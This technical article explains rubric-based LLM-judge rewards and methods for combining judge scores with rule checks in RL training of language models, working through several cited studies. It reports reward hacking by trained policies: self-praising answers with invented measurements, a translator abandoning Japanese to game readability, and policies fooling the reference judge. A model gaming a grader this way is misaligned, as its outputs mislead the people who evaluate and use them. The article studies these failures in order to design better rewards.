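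"Is overly verbose" is also a poor criterion because it isn't objective. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) list "Response is too verbose" as an example to avoid for this reason. They ask for criteria that test one idea each, have a yes-or-no answer, and contain everything a grader needs to know. "Repeats a point it has already made" would be easier to check, and a program can check a word limit.

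Rubrics can also be combined with the other two forms of judgement. The judge can read the whole rubric and give one overall grade, weighing the criteria itself. It can also apply the rubric to two answers at once. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge marks both answers on every criterion, identifies which does better on each, and picks an overall winner. Its instructions are to ignore length, formatting polish and writing style unless a criterion asks about them.

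### Two studies that established rubric rewards

Wolfe describes rubrics as the result of people gradually making the instructions for LLM judges more specific. Constitutional AI had already used written principles as a source of reward for safety training. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, included criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. In July 2025, two studies turned criteria written for each prompt into a general training signal.

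*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. They trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt. The main judge was GPT-4o-mini, a closed model.

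In the best version, the judge saw the rubric and gave one grade from 1 to 10. This produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over asking for the same grade without a rubric. Adding up the criteria with a formula worked slightly worse. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

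The larger gain was on HealthBench, where GPT-4o-mini, which had supplied the reward, also graded the answers. The science test has fixed correct answers, so it is harder to raise the score just by matching a judge's preferences.

A smaller experiment, which trained on HealthBench prompts, helps to show where the gain came from.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
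| Only the prompt | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%. For chat prompts without a reference, the comparable figure is 32.0%, though this is also a medical result.

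The labels and the pitfalls did not measurably improve the score. The full rubrics scored 37.2%, compared with 38.8% without the labels and 37.2% without the pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that anticipating the mistakes that matter is difficult for a model. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed. One of their medical pitfalls describes a fault (not mentioning the risks of overcorrection), while one science pitfall describes good behaviour (not making a certain false assumption). Both carry a weight of −1, so a formula that treats them alike would reward a fault in one of the two cases.

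The other study, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, small Qwen models wrote answers of varying quality. The open-weight Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then listed the ways such answers could fail, turned them into yes-or-no questions, and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100.

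The same 72-billion-parameter model judged the answers, scoring each one from 0 to 100 on each question, and the researchers averaged 25 sampled scores. When the model was confident that code could check a requirement exactly, it also wrote a program to do so, and the program's result counted as much as the judge's score. Of two answers, the one with the higher weighted average across the questions was treated as better. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO rather than GRPO.

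One example is a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. The program gave both 100.

In the results below, the FollowBench score is the average share of answers that satisfy every constraint in the prompt, and the InFoBench score is the share of requirements met. The last two columns are win rates on chat benchmarks, one adjusted for style and the other for length.

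| Source of the preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Judge and programs with checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist made the same judge more useful on all four tests. Checklists worked better than the reward model for training a model to follow detailed instructions, but the reward model did better on both chat benchmarks, so the claim in the paper's title is too broad for chat.

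The programs had mixed effects too. Removing them lowered the FollowBench score from 75.3 to 73.8. But when the researchers started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no assistant training, the policy did better without the programs on FollowBench and both chat benchmarks.

In early runs, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added one criterion to every checklist, with the full weight of 100, that required the answer to address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone.

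Since then, rubric rewards have spread to tasks that a program can already check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that uses these rewards to grade the reasoning behind a correct final answer.

### Why run the judge on open weights?

The volume of grading is one reason to use an open-weight judge, since a team that runs the judge itself pays for machines rather than for each call. *Nemotron 3 Nano* trained on 128 prompts at a time with 16 rollouts each, which makes 2,048 comparisons per step even with the circular scheme, where each rollout is compared only with the next. Rubrics can also need many calls. Checking an average of 7.5 criteria one at a time for 16 rollouts takes 120 calls per prompt, as many as comparing every pair of rollouts. Grading all the criteria in one call avoids this, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that it made little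 difference to accuracy.

A downloaded model also stays the same. If a provider updates a hosted judge mid-run, scores from before and after the update aren't comparable, and nobody can repeat the experiment later. Liu and colleagues had this concern even for evaluation, and chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5 partly because its versions were more clearly identified.

Open weights give full access to the token probabilities needed to compute the expected score, whereas a hosted service may return only text. They also expose the judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues picked gpt-oss-120b as their reference judge partly because smaller judges could learn to imitate this visible reasoning.

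Perhaps the largest benefit of an open-weight judge is that a team can fine-tune it. Raychev and colleagues tested a Qwen3 judge with 4 billion parameters on pairs of human-written stories. Before training, it agreed with their reference judge on 60.0% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning raised agreement to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts raised it to 83.2%. NVIDIA trained its much larger judge in a similar way, with a penalty that grew with the distance between the judge's scores and those in the preference data.

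A team that uses an open-weight judge has to find the hardware to run it and may have to accept a weaker judge. An open-weight judge isn't necessarily cheaper, either. Mahmoud and colleagues found GPT-OSS-120B substantially more expensive to run than the closed GPT-4o-mini.

A rubric can partly make up for a judge's weakness. Gunjal and colleagues tested this, again on medical questions, with an open Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters. The trained policy scored 22.0% without rubrics and 26.7% with them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and no rubrics, the policy scored 25.3%. But with a 14-billion-parameter judge, rubrics raised the policy's score by only 0.1 points.

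### What does a more accurate judge cost?

Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges already needed as many machines as the policy. They found that comparing answers in pairs took roughly six times as long as scoring each answer on its own with the same hardware, so they tried pairwise judging only on a small scale.

Repeated scoring also takes a lot of computing time. With 25 samples per checklist question, Viswanathan and colleagues needed 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors to grade the answers, then about 3 hours to train the policy. Using five samples cut the grading time to 40 hours. The resulting policy was about as good on two of the instruction-following tests but less consistent on FollowBench, particularly for constraints on content.

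Longer reasoning improves a judge's agreement with a stronger judge, but by less and less as the reasoning gets longer. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on general user prompts, each to imitate a different amount of reasoning by gpt-oss-120b. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

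| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Going from low to medium adds about 157 tokens and 6.1 points, and going from medium to high adds about 780 more tokens and another 3.3 points.

The choice of model can matter far more than that. Mahmoud and colleagues had several judges grade answers to 1,000 medical prompts against rubrics, then compared each verdict with the majority verdict of a panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel on 92.1% of criteria and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B on 90.4%, both close to GPT-5. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched it on 61.9%. These percentages are shares of matching verdicts, so they can't be compared with the alpha values in the table.

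Nearly all of the Qwen model's errors were generous. In 37.1% of all verdicts, it credited an answer with meeting a criterion that the panel said was not met, and it made the opposite mistake in only 1%. In the vaccine example, a judge like this might overlook the unexplained "antibodies" and raise the reward from 0.6 to 0.9. The policy would then earn no extra reward for explaining the word.

A judge's agreement on a fixed set of answers doesn't reliably predict how well it will train a policy. The Skywork reward model was considerably more accurate than the checklists on a standard preference test, but models trained with it were worse at following detailed instructions than models trained with the checklists.

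Raychev and colleagues found a similar reversal in creative writing. Their judges that reasoned first were more accurate than those that answered immediately at every size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judge that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak score from a 32-billion-parameter reference judge. For some reasoning judges, an earlier, less accurate checkpoint produced a better policy than the most accurate one. The reference judge was trained on Reddit votes and matched them on 79% of held-out pairs.

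Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning, although their highest-scoring policies had learned to fool the reference judge. The conclusions may differ because the judges learned to reason in different ways. Liu and colleagues' successful reasoning judges had first imitated the reference judge's reasoning. When the researchers skipped that stage and used only reinforcement learning, the policies did badly. Raychev and colleagues had trained all their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone.

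## How are the separate scores combined into one reward?

GRPO's advantage formula takes one reward per rollout, so the trainer must combine the judge's grade and the rule results into one number. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the vaccine question, which requires an answer of fewer than 120 words with no bullet points. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, and each rule returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

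| Answer | Judge | Length rule | Format rule | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: excellent, but too long | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| B: good, keeps both rules | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| C: decent, but uses bullets | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| D: poor, keeps both rules | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |

### The weighted sum

The simplest method multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$R = w_J J + w_L L + w_F F$$

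Here $J$, $L$ and $F$ are the judge, length and format scores. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common way to combine several reward models.

With every weight at 1, B correctly ranks first, but D, the poor answer, beats A, which the judge scored highest. The average reward is 2.1, so GRPO gives D an advantage of +0.25 and A an advantage of −0.49. Training therefore makes the poor explanation more likely and the excellent one less likely.

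A larger judge weight reverses this. A beats D when $0.9w_J + 1 > 0.2w_J + 2$, which means $w_J > 1.43$. Above 5, however, A also beats B, so a slightly better long answer scores higher than a good short one despite the length rule. Another group of answers would have different thresholds.

Whether D should lose to A depends on why the rule exists. If the text has to fit into a box that holds 120 words, A is useless and the original order is defensible. If the limit is only the designer's guess about what readers like, the order is wrong. A weighted sum applies the same exchange rate in both cases. (The weights a designer writes down may also differ from the ones that take effect, and some trainers normalise each score separately before adding.)

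Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, published a recipe of this kind. They trained models to answer questions about images, using 600,000 examples in six categories. Only one category, captioning and instruction following, resembles ordinary chat. The reward was

$$R = 0.8\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{overlong}}$$

The format score checks the tags around the reasoning and the answer. The last term is DAPO's linear penalty, which grows to a full point over the final 2,048 tokens before the maximum length. $R_{\text{acc}}$ depends on the task. A program compares numbers or multiple-choice letters with the known answer, while Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10. Where a task needs both kinds of check, each counts for half:

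$$R_{\text{acc}} = 0.5\,R_{\text{program}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{judge}}$$

$R_{\text{program}}$ is the share of explicit instructions that the answer follows, and $R_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's grade rescaled from 0 to 1. An answer that follows three of four instructions and gets a grade of 7 has an $R_{\text{acc}}$ of 0.71. With correct tags and an acceptable length, its total reward is 0.77.

Despite the even split, the value of one instruction relative to one grade from the judge depends on how many instructions the prompt has. One grade is always worth 0.044 of the total. One instruction is worth 0.1 in a prompt with four instructions, more than two grades, but only 0.04 in a prompt with ten.

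Sarch and colleagues did not compare the even split with other weights, and they used it for only one of their 59 datasets, which had about 17,000 examples. When they left out open-ended data and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the other five categories with a simple answer format, its score on captioning and instruction following fell from 64.8 to 26.8 because it answered everything tersely. A better system prompt and answer format raised the score to 47.7, and adding the open-ended category, with its judge and program rewards, raised it to 70.6. The judges in these evaluations were Qwen3-32B, which had also supplied the training reward, and a related model that accepts images, so some of the last gain may reflect the training judge's biases.

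In early runs, the policy also added remarks such as "This satisfies all requirements", along with invented pixel measurements and colour codes. The researchers told the judge to give the lowest grade to any answer that commented on its own quality. They report that this was enough to solve the problem, but give no figures. In the blended tasks, though, the lowest grade removes only the judge's half, so a self-praising answer that follows every instruction and has the right tags still earns 0.6, slightly more than the 0.58 earned by an honest answer that follows half the instructions and gets a 5 from the judge.

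### Dividing the criteria before training

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a weighted sum, but assigns each requirement to a checker in advance. GPT-5 reads each prompt and writes a weighted rubric for it. Separately, a smaller open-weight model looks in the prompt for explicit requirements that code can check, such as word limits, required phrases and formatting rules, and writes a program for each. The judge handles requirements that depend on meaning.

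During training, the open-weight Qwen3.5-35B-A3B marks each rubric criterion as met, partly met or not met. The same model also gives the whole answer a grade from 0 to 10, because an answer can satisfy every criterion separately and still read badly. With $s_r$ for the rubric score, $s_c$ for the share of programs that the answer passes and $s_g$ for the overall grade, all between 0 and 1, the reward is

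$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha} & \text{if the prompt has checkable requirements} \\[2ex] \dfrac{s_r + \alpha s_g}{1 + \alpha} & \text{if it has none} \end{cases}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the programs determine a third of the reward whether the prompt has one checkable requirement or ten. The researchers lowered $\alpha$ steadily during training, and the programs' share approaches a half as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

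This formula would rank A above D, assuming the rubric score and the overall grade both equal the judge's score in the table. A passes one of its two checks, so its reward is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3, or 0.77, while D's is 0.47. With $\alpha$ at zero, A still leads by 0.70 to 0.60. Averaging the two rules into one score halves the weight of each, which raises the judge's relative weight above the required 1.43.

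Weng and colleagues tested what each part of the reward contributes by training the same 7-billion-parameter model, a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, with different parts. The prompts covered instruction following, writing and practical decisions, which are closer to chat than image questions are. WritingBench uses a language model to grade writing.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
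| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall grade only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall grade | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall grade and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The programs added 3.5 points on IFEval, where code decides the score, and 0.9 on writing. Adding the overall grade to the rubric changed the scores by a point or less, about as much as they varied between repeated evaluations. On RewardBench v2, where a scorer ranks finished answers, the same addition raised accuracy from 77.0 to 84.7. Here again, a better score on fixed answers did not bring a comparable improvement in training.

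Dividing the scoring between a judge and programs leaves two gaps. If the user sets no length limit, no program checks the answer's length. Weng and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward doesn't resolve severe disagreement between its parts, so an answer with a very low score from the judge and a perfect score from the programs gets a middling score overall.

### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

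Better weights cannot always solve the problem. Every answer the policy could write can be plotted on a graph, with brevity on the horizontal axis and the judge's score on the vertical axis. The Pareto front is the set of answers for which no other answer is at least as good on both axes and better on one.

On this graph, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The answer with the highest reward is the last point the line touches as it moves away from the origin without changing slope. If the front bulges outward, every answer on it gets the highest reward under some choice of weights. If the front has a dent, no choice of weights gives the highest reward to an answer inside it, because at least one of the two answers at the dent's edges always has a higher total.

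Suppose three answers have judge and brevity scores of (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9). The middle answer is on the Pareto front because neither of the others matches it on both scores. If the weights add up to 1, its weighted sum is always 0.5, while one of the other two always gets at least 0.55, so tuning the weights can't select the balanced answer. Multiplying the scores does select it, with 0.25 against 0.18 for each of the others, because the lines of equal reward are then curves that can reach the part of the front that bends inward.

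A policy can also mix answers, writing the long one half the time and the short one half the time. Its average scores are then (0.55, 0.55), better than the balanced answer on both counts, so the dent disappears when scores are averaged over many samples. But each user receives only one answer, which is either too long or too thin.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which no linear combination of rewards produces the desired policy. The paper concerns reinforcement learning in general, not language models. Whether quality and brevity trade off this way in chat would have to be tested, and the answer probably varies between prompts.

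### Gates

A gate pays one reward only if another has reached a threshold. If the threshold is $\tau$ and the judge's score controls the payment for the rules, the formula is

$$R = J + \mathbb{1}[J \ge \tau]\,(L + F)$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, answer D gets no reward for following the rules, so its total reward falls from 2.2 to 0.2. The rewards for the other three answers don't change. The table shows that the direction of the gate matters.

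| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no gate | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Rules count only if the judge gives at least 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Nothing counts unless the format is valid | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Judge counts only if both rules pass | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Lowest of the three scores | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |

Only the gate on the judge's score puts A above D. The other three make the rules stricter, which suits requirements an answer must meet to be usable. The earlier studies used gates in both directions. NVIDIA gave its brevity bonus only to high-quality answers, and Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model's score only to answers that had passed an instruction check.

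Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WIDESEEK-R1*, put the gate on format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to run a team of search agents and report the findings as a Markdown table. The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ans}} + r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{tool}} - r_{\text{len}} & \text{if the format is valid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The answer score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the table's cells match the correct ones, so this reward uses no LLM judge. Valid formatting adds 0.1, and using the browsing tool at least once adds 0.05. The length penalty starts at 3,000 tokens and reaches 0.1 at 5,000.

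These sizes work well together. A valid format never scores lower than an invalid one, because even a useless, overlong table from a run that never opened a browser gets 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The content score is much larger than everything else, so small bonuses can't make up for a bad table. The drawback is that a table with every cell right but invalid formatting gets 0, less than the 0.15 that a validly formatted table with every cell wrong can get. That makes sense when another program has to read the table, but in chat, a reader can usually still understand an answer with a broken table.

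The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from a games lab at the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a stricter version for characters that chat with players. Its reward is the lowest of three pass-or-fail scores:

$$R = \min(r_{\text{format}},\, r_{\text{length}},\, r_{\text{diversity}})$$

The format rule checks the marks that separate actions from speech. The length rule allows 1 to 100 characters of speech, and the diversity rule fails a reply if any of its sentences is too similar to something the character said earlier. A reply gets no reward unless it passes all three rules.

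As with any pass-or-fail rule, the policy learns from this reward only when some rollouts pass and others fail. Kuaishou's model met this condition because it produced long replies, formatting errors and repetitions only some of the time. But a reply that broke one rule scored no better than one that broke all three. The reward also included no judge, so interesting and dull replies that followed the rules scored the same.

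Gates have a weakness at the threshold. Two answers that keep both rules and get 0.49 and 0.51 from the judge receive rewards of 0.49 and 2.51, so random noise in the judge's score decides most of the reward. The policy also has a strong incentive to get just past the threshold by any means that works on the judge. Above the threshold, the rules have the same weight relative to the judge's score as they would without a gate. A mediocre answer with a judge score of 0.5 gets 2.5 if it keeps both rules, and still beats A.

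### A transform with diminishing returns

A trainer can replace a sharp threshold with a curve on which each further improvement in a score adds less to the reward. Wang and colleagues base their curve on how reward models learn. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of pairwise preferences, the probability that a reader prefers the first of two answers is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the first and second answers. If the first answer's reward is 2.2 points higher, the reader has a 90% chance of preferring it.

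They call an answer good if a reader would prefer it to a reference answer with reward $r^{\text{ref}}$. The transformed reward is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good, and the total is the sum over the properties:

$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgements of the separate properties are independent, the sum is therefore the log-probability that the answer is good on all of those properties.

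In their worked example, a balanced answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while a lopsided answer has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Adding the raw rewards gives both answers the same total of 4.4 (2.2 + 2.2 for the balanced answer and −0.2 + 4.6 for the lopsided one). The transform favours the balanced answer because it has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both properties, compared with 45% for the lopsided answer.

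An extra point of raw reward adds about 0.92 to the transformed reward when the raw score is three points below the reference, but only about 0.03 when it is three points above. The policy therefore gains little from raising scores that are already high, which are also the scores where a reward model is least reliable.

Wang and colleagues tested this on conversations between people and an assistant, with one learned reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO. An answer counted as a win if a larger, separate reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The sum of transformed rewards won more often than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, and the two scores were more often close together. In runs on helpfulness alone, the transform also made the policy much less likely to write its answers as lists,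 a known shortcut to a high score. However, the separate reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have missed errors it shared with the rewards used in training.

The choice of reference matters, because using zero for every prompt made results worse than no transform at all. For harmlessness alone, the researchers used a stock refusal as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on each prompt.

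Length and format rules need adapting, because a failed rule scores 0 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. A designer could treat the judge's score as a probability and count a failed rule as, say, a 30% chance that the answer is acceptable. A would then score 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and beat D, which scores 0.2. If a failure counts as 10%, A scores 0.09 and loses. A wins only when a failure counts as more than about 22%, so the designer still has to choose a number that acts as a weight.

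GRPO's group normalisation also undoes part of the transform's benefit. If a group contains only two answers, with a 99% and a 99.9% chance of being good, their transformed rewards differ by less than 0.01, but normalisation magnifies that gap again. The transform still helps when the group includes a failure on one property, because that failure then accounts for most of the spread in rewards.

### A constraint with an adjustable weight

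The last method replaces fixed weights with targets. A designer might ask for the highest average judge score at which at least 90% of answers keep the length limit. In general, if $v_0$ is the average of the main reward and $v_i$ the average of another score with target $\theta_i$, the problem is to maximise $v_0$ subject to $v_i \ge \theta_i$. The standard solution gives each target a weight $\mu_i$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

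$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \ge 0}\; v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

The trainer updates the multipliers along with the policy. After each step, it raises $\mu_i$ in proportion to the shortfall $\theta_i - v_i$, or lowers it if the policy has exceeded the target, but never below zero. Suppose the length rule's weight $\mu_i$ is 0.5, the step size is 0.5, and the target is for 90% of answers to stay within the length limit. If only 60% do, the shortfall of 0.3 raises the weight to 0.65. Once 95% do, the weight starts to fall and the judge's score counts for more.

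At any single step, the reward is still a weighted sum. With the judge's weight at 1, A beats D only while the length weight is below 0.7. If the policy often breaks the limit, the length weight can rise above 0.7, and D will again get the higher reward. The method also controls only averages, so a policy could meet a 90% target by answering every simple question briefly and exceeding the limit on every difficult one.

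Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used multipliers to keep scores from rising too far. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for matching the wording of a reference reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking or informing. In place of human ratings, they averaged several other automatic measures of text quality and variety. As either reward rose, this average improved up to a turning point, which they called the *proxy point*, and then declined. When they fitted the average as a function of both rewards, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points they had found separately, so a designer can't safely tune each score on its own.

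Their best variant kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding both rewards at their proxy points. Its multipliers could become negative, so a score above its target lowered the total reward. This variant outperformed PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had allowed ten preliminary runs to tune each method. It also stayed more stable when they trained for three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results.

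The multipliers were unstable, so the researchers had to bound them. When the updates used too much momentum, a multiplier stayed high long after the policy had met its target. The theory guarantees convergence only under simplifying conditions, and only for the average of the policies over the run, not the final one. A trainer also can't copy the final multipliers into an ordinary weighted sum, because fixed weights may not lead to the same policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that classical multiplier methods can fail for a related reason. They address this by giving the policy the current multipliers as an input and continuing to update them while it acts.

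The biggest practical obstacle is finding the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues had to measure true quality repeatedly, which in chat requires people or a reference judge. They also tried searching for the targets within a single run, which saved computing time but sometimes settled on a pair that was only locally best. A default length limit poses the same difficulty, since someone has to decide what share of answers should stay within it. There is little evidence for modern assistants. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a reward model built on a language model, but it uses only one reward, so it does not test how well multipliers balance a judge against rules.

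## Do the stated weights decide what the assistant learns?

GRPO learns only from differences between the rollouts for one prompt, so a reward's influence on training depends on how much it varies among them as well as on its weight. This is why a judge with a weight of 0.8 often has no more influence than a length rule with a weight of 0.2.

In the extreme case, the weight has no effect. Suppose the judge gives four explanations of vaccines the same score, and two of them exceed the word limit. Only the length score varies, and its weight cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a weight of 10. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar failure in agents that earned an extra prediction reward at every step. When every attempt in a group failed, that small reward could supply nearly all the variation. Changing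 its coefficient over a tenfold range had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting.

### A reward's spread counts as much as its weight

If the rewards are independent, the share of reward $k$ in the variance of the weighted sum is

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{w_k^2\,\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\,\sigma_j^2}$$

where $w_k$ is the reward's weight and $\sigma_k$ its standard deviation across the rollouts. A judge that uses only a small part of its scale might have a deviation of 0.1. A pass-or-fail rule that half the rollouts pass has a deviation of 0.5. With equal weights, the judge supplies 0.01 of a total variance of 0.26, or about 4%. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 its share rises to 39%, still less than half.

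The shares also change during training. If a fraction $p$ of the rollouts pass a rule, the rule's score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which falls from 0.5 when 50% pass to 0.3 when 90% pass and 0.1 when 99% pass. If the judge's standard deviation stays at 0.1, its share under equal weights is 4%, 10% and 50% at those three pass rates. The policy therefore learns mostly from the rule at first, and the judge's influence grows as fewer answers break the rule.

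*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result. When the group is very large and the rewards are uncorrelated, a reward's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. In the equal-weight example, the correlation is 0.20 for the judge and 0.98 for the rule. Squaring each correlation gives that reward's share of the variance.

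Their remedy, MO-GRPO, divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards together. They tested it on translation from English into easily readable Japanese, with one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English paraphrases scored 0.99 for readability. When GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with the starting model's, it preferred the GRPO model's in 35.6% of comparisons and the MO-GRPO model's in 68.8%.

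Improving the reward can achieve much of what MO-GRPO does. When the same model translated into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO policy's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for answering in the wrong language reduced these figures to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the win rates were then close (71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO).

Ichihara and colleagues also tested a quality score together with a length rule on everyday instructions, a task much closer to chat. The quality score came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model that tends to prefer long answers, and the length rule favoured answers close in length to a reference text. With a Qwen policy, GRPO raised the quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO finished at 5.51 and 0.44, both close to their starting values.

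The researchers consider this the right outcome because the two rewards conflict. The same result could also mean that the rewards cancelled each other and the policy learned very little. They report only the two training scores for this test, and those don't show which policy wrote better answers.

### Different results can get the same advantage

Adding the rewards before normalising them also discards information. With two rollouts, GRPO keeps only the order of the totals. If one answer fails both of two pass-or-fail rules, the other gets an advantage of +0.71 whether it passes one rule or both.

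Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this example in *GDPO*, a January paper from NVIDIA, to argue for normalising each reward separately, which gives the better answer an advantage of +0.71 for passing one rule and +1.41 for passing both. Separate normalisation also produced more distinct sets of advantages than GRPO in every case they counted, and the gap grew with the number of rollouts or rewards.

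GDPO doesn't recover every distinction. In another example from Liu, Dong and colleagues, two rollouts pass only the first rule and a third passes only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. It does for each rule separately, giving (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second. But with equal weights, the two sets again add up to zero.

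### How GDPO works

GDPO stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It replaces GRPO's single normalisation with three steps.

1. For each prompt, it takes one reward at a time, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation.
2. It multiplies each result by the designer's weight and adds them up for each rollout.
3. It normalises these sums again, using the mean and standard deviation over all the prompts in the batch.

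The first step is the same as MO-GRPO's. The third step keeps the updates from growing as the designer adds rewards, and without it training sometimes failed to converge. It also keeps a weight from canceling when only one reward varies within a group. If that reward has a low weight, the group gets a smaller update than others in the batch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to switch a trainer to this method with one setting in TRL, Hugging Face's training library.

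Here are the four vaccine answers again, with every weight at 1. The GDPO column gives the sums before the batch step. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which makes the GRPO advantages slightly smaller than those in the previous section.

| Answer | Judge | Length rule | Format rule | GDPO | GRPO on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: excellent, but too long | 1.02 | −1.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | −0.43 |
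| B: good, keeps both rules | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| C: decent, but uses bullets | 0.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 | −1.00 | −1.07 |
| D: poor, keeps both rules | −1.36 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.36 | 0.21 |

A now beats D. The standard deviation is 0.29 for the judge's scores and 0.50 for each rule's scores, so normalising them separately has the same effect as giving the judge 1.7 times the weight of each rule. That is above the 1.43 needed for A to win. But no designer chose the 1.7 ratio, and it will be different for the next group of answers.

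### What GDPO gained on tool calling

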